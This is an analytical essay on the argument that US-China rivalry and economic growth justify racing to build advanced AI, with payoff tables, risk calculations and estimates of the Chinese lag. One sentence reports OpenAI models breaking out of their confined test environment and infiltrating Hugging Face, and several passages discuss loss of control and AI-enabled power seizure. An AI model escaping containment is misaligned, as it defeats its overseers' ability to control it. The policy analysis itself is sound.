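# The "race and prosperity" argument against slowing AI development, and how chipmakers and AI firms use it

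## What the argument claims, and what it opposes

The race and prosperity argument is that rivalry with other countries, especially China, and the gains from economic growth justify continuing to develop artificial intelligence rapidly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked developers to slow the improvement of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Within a week Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, advised going "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*.

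The argument was already familiar in Washington. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical case against the race, collects some of the argument's main statements. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI, and a year later the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. The day after Amodei's appeal, when reporters asked whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins".

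Amodei himself accepts much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. So the two camps share several premises but draw different conclusions from them.

### The six premises

Few speakers give the whole argument at once. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI brings great power and great wealth to whoever has it.
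2. A rival is trying to get it first.
3. Slowing at home does not slow the rival.
4. Losing to the rival would be worse than the risks that come with speed.
5. Delay forgoes economic growth.
6. Speed need not reduce safety.

How much power is at stake depends on what "advanced AI" means. Speakers usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at the level of the most competent humans in every field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI less strictly, as AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform, and reserves "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest humans in all areas.

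The strongest form of the claim about power is that AI able to do AI research would speed up the making of better AI, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Whoever entered the loop first, even by a little, would pull further ahead each month. The leader would then turn better AI into weapons, cyberattacks and factory output that no rival could match. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of the term Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, wrote of "complete world domination".

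Any of those steps could fail. A milder version of the premise doesn't depend on any of them. It holds that better AI makes a country richer and better armed, roughly as electricity did, without letting it dominate others. This is much easier to believe, but it gives less reason to hurry, because a country that falls behind can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that "there is no GDP race", because a race needs a finishing line and this kind of contest has none.

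Chinese enthusiasm for AI doesn't by itself establish the premise about a rival, which concerns who builds the strongest models first. A government can push hard for diffusion, the spread of existing AI through firms and public services, without trying to reach AGI before anyone else.

Analysts measure a country's lead in AI capability by how many months its best models are ahead of another country's. Suppose the US led China by eight months and China's pace did not depend on what the US did. A three-month US delay would then cut the lead to five months. If Chinese developers also slowed down, either because they learn a lot from American models or for reasons of their own, the lead would shrink by less than three months.

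It is easy to misread the premise about losing as a comparison of two disasters, defeat by an authoritarian state on one side and loss of control over AI on the other. For a decision, what matters is how far slowing changes the chance of each. Let L be the harm of losing and C the harm of an AI catastrophe, on the same scale. Slowing raises the chance of losing by some amount a, lowers the chance of catastrophe by some amount b, and forgoes growth worth G. Leaving other effects aside, slowing is a mistake only if

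a × L + G > b × C.

Someone who thinks defeat by China would be the worst possible outcome can still favour a delay that hardly changes who wins. The claim that speed need not reduce safety amounts to saying that b is close to zero. If that is right, even a modest loss of growth is enough reason not to slow down.

L also differs from country to country. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian defence ministry, Späth (2026) argues that the US and China really are in a race that the first to finish wins. Other states can get AI that is good enough for their strategic purposes without building frontier models, because models that anyone can download have tended to catch up within months. On this view, a European minister who repeats the American argument is relying on a premise that holds for the US but not for the minister's own country.

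The strong form of the growth premise is that delay postpones every benefit of AI, including medical ones. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and if he is right, a year's delay would mean more deaths as well as lost money. Trump, phoning in to a conference where Huang was on stage, called data centers the oil of the next 20 to 25 years and a source of riches for people and states, as 龙 reported in *黄仁勋发声*. Neither claim establishes how much of the growth depends on stronger models and how much on wider use of existing ones. Amodei guesses that businesses have tapped only 5 to 10% of the value that would be available to them even if models stopped improving, according to 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). If that is roughly right, a lot of growth could continue while the development of stronger models is paused.

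Huang treats safety as an engineering problem, in which a company that doubts its product holds it back and fixes it while the rest of the industry carries on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, before arguing against racing, set out a different safety argument against slowing down. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend, needs capable systems to study and may one day use them as researchers, so slowing frontier development would also slow safety work. This seems a better argument than Huang's, which covers only the release of products. Holding back a release does not prevent harm during testing, which is when OpenAI's models broke out of their confined environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

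### Two arguments in one

The premises about power, the rival and the consequences of losing support the conclusion that this country should not slow down alone. The premises about wealth, growth and safety support the broader conclusion that nobody should slow down, whatever the rival does. People treat the two as one argument, but if China agreed to slow down as well and both sides kept the agreement, only the rivalry objection would be removed. The prosperity objection would remain, because slowing down would still mean forgoing growth.

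The two arguments also differ on how to treat competitors. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state that races prioritizes slowing its competitors' frontier development as well as not slowing its own. The prosperity argument gives no reason to hold a competitor back, so a company that wants to sell to both countries has a reason to prefer it.

Huang's interview with CBS is a fairly pure example of the prosperity half of the argument. Asked whether slowing down might hurt America's standing against China, Huang replied that the US should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else", and spoke of the industry's part in American prosperity, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. His answer doesn't depend on competition with China, unlike Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", which makes sense only if there is a rival.

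The rivalry and prosperity halves of the argument often rest on different pictures of the technology. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else, which is the strongest form of the rivalry case. Under the replacement doctrine, which suits the prosperity case, AI does many human tasks faster and more cheaply than people do, but gives no state a weapon with which to prevail over the others. Taken strictly, the two doctrines contradict each other, so a speaker cannot consistently predict both world domination for the winner and business as usual for the economy.

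Many experts hedge, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge, and it is coherent to be certain of large growth while seeing only some chance of dominance. Their remaining category, the extinction doctrine, poses a problem for both the race and prosperity halves of the argument. Its adherents expect progress about as fast as the dominance camp does, but they doubt that anyone will control the result, so to them it hardly matters which country gets there first.

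### What "slowing" can mean

Pacing, the mildest deliberate form of slowdown, means slowing frontier development without stopping it, for example through waiting periods between model generations. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so critics who reply that America cannot risk stopping are not addressing his proposal.

A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models. An open letter in 2023 asked every lab to pause for at least six months. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. If only one company pauses, the loss falls mainly on that company, since its domestic competitors carry on and the country's lead may barely change. Even Huang has allowed for something like this, saying in August 2026 that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina,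 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

The rivalry premises best fit a national moratorium. It would bind every developer in one country and none abroad, so the added chance of losing (*a*) could be large.

The objection that a rival will not slow down does not apply to an international agreement, because the agreement would require the rival to slow down too. Gonzalez (2026) notes in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that Altman has called for a compact between Washington and Beijing. The versions of such a deal in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) range in scope from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, through testing before release, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The serious worry is cheating, so any agreement depends on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are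 keeping their word.

Most ordinary regulation, such as rules on safety tests, incident reports, liability and copyright, is not meant to slow AI development, though complying with it takes time and money. The distinction between ordinary regulation and deliberate slowing is not perfectly sharp, since a law can also set the pace on purpose, and in November Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

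People often raise the same objection to these much milder rules as to a national moratorium. In its proposals for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI opposed regulating the use of copyrighted material, saying that such regulation would damage America's prospects in the AGI race against China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this as an example of racing rhetoric. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, and a rule that requires permission or payment makes some of that text expensive and some of it unavailable. If Chinese developers ignore the rule, they have an advantage.

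OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a developer with less data may well build a worse model. But a copyright rule doesn't stop anyone from training one. The rivalry premises apply only if the rule would shorten the lead by enough months to affect who wins, and OpenAI would need an estimate to show that. Without one, the same reasoning would work against corporate tax or building permits. Trump's reply has the same problem, because the reporters had asked about both slowing down and regulation, and he answered both with one sentence. Huang made the wider claim openly at Dreamforce, a software conference, days after Amodei's essay, saying "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

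### Who pays whom

The people who make the argument earn their money at different points in one supply chain. Individuals and firms pay AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, either by subscription or by the amount of AI they use. Developers spend much of that income, together with their investors' money, on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

Most developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, which own the data centers. The biggest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Google also builds models and designs its own chips. The cloud companies buy chips from designers, especially Nvidia. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, Huang calls Nvidia a platform, "something that you build other things upon", and says that customers need software and applications on top before they can use the technology.

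Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make the processors. It pays other suppliers for memory and for packaging, the step that joins the parts into a working unit. In an interview transcript that thetranscriptdesk published as *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said Nvidia's filings showed almost $100 billion in purchase commitments to such suppliers, and cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that they would reach $250 billion. Huang agreed that the commitments were enormous.

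The factories buy their machines from equipment makers, one of which, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Späth finds near-monopolies at every layer of the chain, and concludes that no state apart from the US and China can realistically secure independent access to all of it. Governments can use these near-monopolies as leverage. Washington can try to slow Chinese AI without slowing American AI through export controls, which forbid the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment abroad or require a license for it. The rivalry premises clearly support that policy, but American chip designers lose customers because of it.

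## If one country slows, will the other win? The strategic argument

The rivalry half of the argument depends on the claim that if a country slows AI development while its rival continues, it will end up at the rival's mercy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case at length in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*.

### The case for racing

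Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology he puts 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI is by then improving itself quickly.

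Nuclear weapons are the obvious reason to doubt this, since it is hard to dominate a country that can destroy your cities. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors would find such a country's submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would disable them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He also thinks defeat could be permanent, because a dictator with an obedient robot army would not have to worry about the coups and uprisings that threatened past dictators.

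Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope for a safety treaty in which China also agrees to stop. He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see the advantage of building it first. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new version of the Manhattan Project, the program that built the first atomic bombs. This was the top of its 32 recommendations to Congress. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the commission defined AGI as systems that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Such systems would be far more capable than AI that can do most office work, and a decisive advantage is more plausible with them than with weaker AI.

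Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce this kind of argument to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that the first country to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, that national security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing for AGI or probably will. The argument appeals only to national self-interest, so a government could accept it without believing that its victory would benefit anyone else.

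### Why racing looks like the only sensible move

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn these assumptions into a two-player game to show what follows from them. Here the players are the US and China, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the US gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the US gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore the better move for the US whatever China does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for China, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

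This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a government that believed its rival's promise to hold back would still do better by racing. The dilemma explains how a government can race even while sincerely wishing that nobody were racing.

The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, and critics of racing dispute the ranking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change it in three steps. Katzke and Futerman had already proposed their own ranking in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The table gives one country's payoffs in each version.

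| | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual restraint is worth more | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A country can still do better by racing even when the race raises the chance of catastrophe, as the second row shows. The value of a mutual race has dropped from 2 to 1, but racing still gets a country 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. So neither country has a reason to change course, even though both are worse off.

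That would be different if a mutual race were worse than letting the rival win, so that its value fell below 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote, since human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary. The game would then be chicken, in which each side should give way if it is sure the other won't. This isn't very reassuring, because each side would gain by convincing the other that it will never stop.

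In the third row, a country that races alone does no better than if both countries held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. Strictly speaking, they are right, but racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would probably race.

The fourth row is a different kind of game, which political scientists call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. If the US is sure that China will hold back, it gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing. If it expects China to race, it should still race. Mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, because neither gains by breaking it.

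Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's result requires only that mutual restraint be better than racing alone, which is true if the extra danger a lone racer runs outweighs the extra power it would win. They get the result by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. A racer can fairly object to that increase, but a smaller one would be enough.

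Let p be the chance that China holds back. With the payoffs in the fourth row, holding back is worth 5p to the US and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above one third. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs the threshold is one ninth, and with the racers' payoffs no value of p is high enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't intend the numbers as exact amounts, but the calculation illustrates a point that Katzke and Futerman make in general terms. They argue that the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side has to be that the other will hold back, so verification could work without being perfect.

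### How much risk is worth taking

A simple example with probabilities makes the trade-off clearer. Score a win as 1, a loss as 0.5 and a catastrophe as 0. Suppose that holding back carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, a 50% chance of winning. Its expected value is

0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675.

Suppose that racing raises the chance of winning to 80%, and that winning is worth 1, losing 0.5 and a catastrophe 0. Without a catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. With a catastrophe risk of r, it is worth 0.9 × (1 − r), which is more than the 0.675 for not racing only if r is below 25%. So on these invented figures, a government should accept up to 15 percentage points of extra catastrophe risk for a much better chance of winning.

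Most of that answer comes from the value of losing. If the other figures stay the same, the limit moves like this:

| Value of losing | Racing pays if its catastrophe risk is below |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 44% |
| 0.25 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 1 (as good as winning) | 10% |

Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to race. Racing at a 30% risk of catastrophe makes sense to someone who thinks defeat means permanent totalitarian rule, but seems reckless to someone who thinks it means being the second-richest country in the world. Anyone who would rather die than live under communist rule ranks defeat below catastrophe, which puts its value outside the table's range. At a value of −0.5, the limit rises to 68%. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, took the opposite view during the work on the atomic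 bomb, when he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

The limit also depends on how much racing raises the chance of winning. If racing raises it only to 60%, and a loss is again worth 0.5, racing is the better choice only when its catastrophe risk is below about 16%.

Katzke and Futerman, who argue for restraint, give an example in which racing is rational. The US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead. But the example leaves out the possibility that the two countries agree not to build, and Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint depends on that possibility.

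*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe does damage C, which can be any size. The winner has a 15% chance of causing one if it raced and no chance if it paused.

Their formulas imply that two evenly matched states in a fairly predictable contest will both race as long as C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. If the contest is less predictable (they double the figure for uncertainty), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed then has less effect on who wins.

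The results are different when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader will pause even if the other state races, since it would still win 62% of the time. But the state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, above which both pause. Between those two values, the leader pauses while the other state races, which is what Americans who argue for racing fear.

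In this model, a state that "pauses" can still reach superintelligence first, and does so with no risk. This is closer to an ideally safe form of pacing than to the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues argue for. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But Root (2026), a researcher at RAND, reached a compatible result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root added cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the contest and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

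### Whether a lead lasts

Being the only country to race gets the top score in the racers' table because the winner is supposed to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might well dominate a country at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The winner would need a large lead, and there are several reasons to expect a small one. Followers can train their models on the leader's outputs. Spies can steal a finished model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can keep out the best-resourced states, most estimates put AI companies at two or three. Military strength also depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics, which would speed up their manufacture, has advanced slowly.

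Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons is also disputed. The political scientist James Fearon discusses it in a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and argues that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Not all critics of racing find this reassuring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares such predictions to gorillas' speculation about how humans might defeat them.

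Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger and concludes that the US should lock down its labs, because he expects China to steal the key algorithms or the models themselves if it doesn't. Better security is surely worth having. But as long as the labs are easy to steal from, faster American progress gives China more to steal, and racing may not lengthen the US lead at all.

His better reply is that AI may start to improve itself very quickly. A stolen model that is three months old could then be obsolete, and followers would have no time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but answer that an AI system gives a country a decisive advantage only while someone in that country controls it, and that control is hardest to keep when AI is improving fastest.

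If leads are as fragile as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, they understate their case in their tables. They cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 but leave the value of holding back alone at 0, even though a country that nobody can dominate hasn't lost everything. If that value were above 1, which is what each side gets when both race, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that races.

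### Preventive war

Katzke and Futerman accept the race advocates' picture of superintelligence and ask how a rival country would react to it. A Chinese government that believed Aschenbrenner would expect an American project to cancel out its nuclear deterrent, so it would have a strong reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

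They reject three ways the US might race without running this risk. China might not realize what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the US would have nobody to beat. The US might keep its project secret, but the enormous data centers and the electricity it needs would be hard to hide. Or China might prefer to take its chances in the race, but only if the race was close, which would leave no time for safety. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because China will keep up if it can steal American work and will have more reason to attack if it can't.

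They cite as evidence a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military force. This is weak evidence of how governments would act, because their members could die in a real war.

Rendall and colleagues are more skeptical about preventive war, even though two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had listed it among the main dangers of racing a year earlier. They argue that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They don't rule out war, because the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share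 of the world's advanced chips.

War could also start by mistake. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no good way to measure how much military power a rival gets from AI. Each side might go into a crisis believing it would win.

Supporters of racing can reply that holding back doesn't remove the danger, because the US would then have to decide whether to attack a Chinese project. One advocate quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that the loser would have no chance to retaliate: "They win and you lose." But if that is true, it also gives whichever side is behind the best reason to attack early.

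### Loss of control

The racers assume that superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power. Katzke and Futerman point out that if so, losing control of it would threaten the survival of the country that built it. They argue that loss of control is also more likely if the assumption is true. For one country's AI to defeat everyone else's armies and AI systems, it would have to improve very suddenly, because gradual progress would give other countries time to keep up. But sudden improvement is the hardest kind to make safe, because methods that control one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones.

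Solving alignment would not remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misaligned AI as one of five routes to catastrophe. The others are a small group using obedient AI to seize power, preventive war, a series of disruptions from which societies can't recover, and a gradual transfer of decisions to AI because people who refuse to rely on it can't compete. Katzke and Futerman are especially worried about a seizure of power. The few people in charge of a successful American project would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the US as well as China, so the US could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

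Aschenbrenner takes loss of control seriously and treats it as a reason to race. With a two-year lead, the US could delay for six months at a critical point, or move much of its compute from making AI stronger to making it safer, but a two-month lead would be too short for either. This is probably the best argument for racing, because it appeals to people who care more about safety than about beating China.

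A lead makes AI safer only if somebody uses it to slow down. Aschenbrenner would do so in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when, by his own account, a few months might decide who dominates the world, so it would take a brave president to stop. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes China wouldn't attack first, and that the US could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable consequences. The plan also assumes that Washington wants to use its lead for safety, but the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about alignment. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the essay's dated forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. That is a bad sign for a plan that needs a government to give up part of its lead voluntarily.

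In his September 2026 appeal, Amodei was in effect proposing to start using the lead this way. Trump's reply suggests he would rather keep the lead.

### Provoking the rival

So far the US has been choosing as though its choice did not affect China's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, because it gives Beijing a reason to fear domination and makes mutual restraint look hopeless. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no country is in that position.

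This changes the result of the worked example, where racing raised the chance of winning from 50% to 80% on the assumption that the rival wouldn't respond. If the rival races too and the two stay evenly matched, the chance of winning goes back to 50%. Racing is then the better choice only if its catastrophe risk is below the 10% risk that comes with holding back.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think American restraint would keep China out of the race. He expects the Chinese government to notice when AI companies earn huge revenues, build trillion-dollar computing clusters and start to automate programming, whatever the US government says about racing. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a related point in 2025 when it argued against a proposed ban on superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, it cited the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach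 superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't amount to a national race, and Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

Aschenbrenner is probably right that Beijing will react more to what American companies achieve than to what American officials say. But if China will join the race because of American progress, slower American progress should delay its entry.

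Nobody in Washington can be certain what China will do, so it makes sense to ask how to limit the harm from guessing wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the US make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the game, this would raise the US payoff from holding back while China races. If that payoff rose from 0 to 0.5 in the version where mutual restraint is worth 5, holding back would become the better choice once the US was 20% sure of Chinese restraint, instead of 33%.

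## Whether China is racing, and how large the American lead is

People who say China is in "the race" may mean that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI, that Chinese companies are, or only that Chinese models are close behind American ones. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, Chinese companies could be trying to build AGI while their government mainly wants better factories, and those companies could be two months or a year behind American ones.

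### What the Chinese government wants

American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Later plans have focused more on using AI than on building the strongest models. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. But in the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, which is less ambitious than what Americans mean by AGI.

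Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer he thinks the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That comparison is close to the milder premise about power.

Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones. It is more telling that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control, because a state-led AGI project would need that control, and the effort would be hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues add that they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained system. The government would probably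 not allow this if it expected AI to decide who rules the world.

Beijing might stop allowing this, though. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialized data and too few advanced chips to rely on scale alone. The chip shortage may not last, which is another reason Chinese policy could change.

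The two committees also report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute help cover the heavy losses of leading Chinese developers. Beijing clearly wants these companies to survive and win customers abroad, since the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But governments subsidize electric cars for the same reasons, so we can't tell from the subsidies whether anyone in Beijing is aiming at AGI.

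China's public position during the autumn's debate about pacing doesn't settle whether it is racing either. Within days of Amodei's appeal, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both the American and Chinese governments were expressing concern about the risks. A government can express concern without being willing to match a slowdown. In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap with the US had shrunk to a record low. So the Chinese state does compare its progress with America's, even if its plans are mostly about something else.

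### What Chinese companies want

Chinese AI companies are more openly ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all talked about pursuing AGI. Transformer discounts these ambitions because the companies have had much less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

That comparison is already a little out of date. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. At that valuation, Z.ai can raise far more than $2 billion, and it was planning a second listing to do so, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

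Chinese executives and scientists also disagree about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, which he thinks must be able to act in the physical world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and integration with physical products, partly because they lack chips and partly because the government rewards these things.

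It seems likely that some Chinese companies want AGI and that their government mostly wants useful AI. This should only partly reassure Americans, because if a Chinese company did build AGI, the government could then take control of it, even if the Five-Year Plan had other goals. But a company that has to earn its own money and find its own chips would be a slower rival than a national project.

### How many months behind

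Analysts usually measure the lead by taking the best Chinese model, finding when an American model first performed as well, and counting the months between the two. This requires a way to compare models that may have been evaluated on different tests.

Epoch AI, a research organization, does it with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item response theory, comes from the study of exams. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability c, and that each test has a difficulty d and a slope k, which measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is then

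1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d))),

so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits these numbers to all the published results at once. A model can get a place on the scale without taking every test, and hard tests tell strong models apart even when they all do well on easy ones.

CAISI uses a similar method with tests that it runs itself. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous analyst's essay, compares Epoch's index with a popular one from the company Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days until open-weight models reached scores that proprietary ones had already achieved. The results vary a lot:

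| Chinese model | Measured by | Time behind the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| The best at each date, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, on Epoch's index | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, on Artificial Analysis's index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
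| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the American lead at 3 to 12 months, a range that covers nearly every estimate in the table.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests matters most. The two figures for Kimi K3 describe the same model in the same week. According to scaling01, 58% of Artificial Analysis's index came from tests of AI agents and short coding problems, and the index took no account of how hard each test was. It was a good guide to everyday usefulness, but it flattered models that were strong at common tasks. (Kimi K3's place on Epoch's index was scaling01's own calculation from early results.)

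At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added harder problems and more tests that it keeps private. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth in the world to twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur who reported the change, thought the new tests were fairer because they reward long, difficult work over answering questions.

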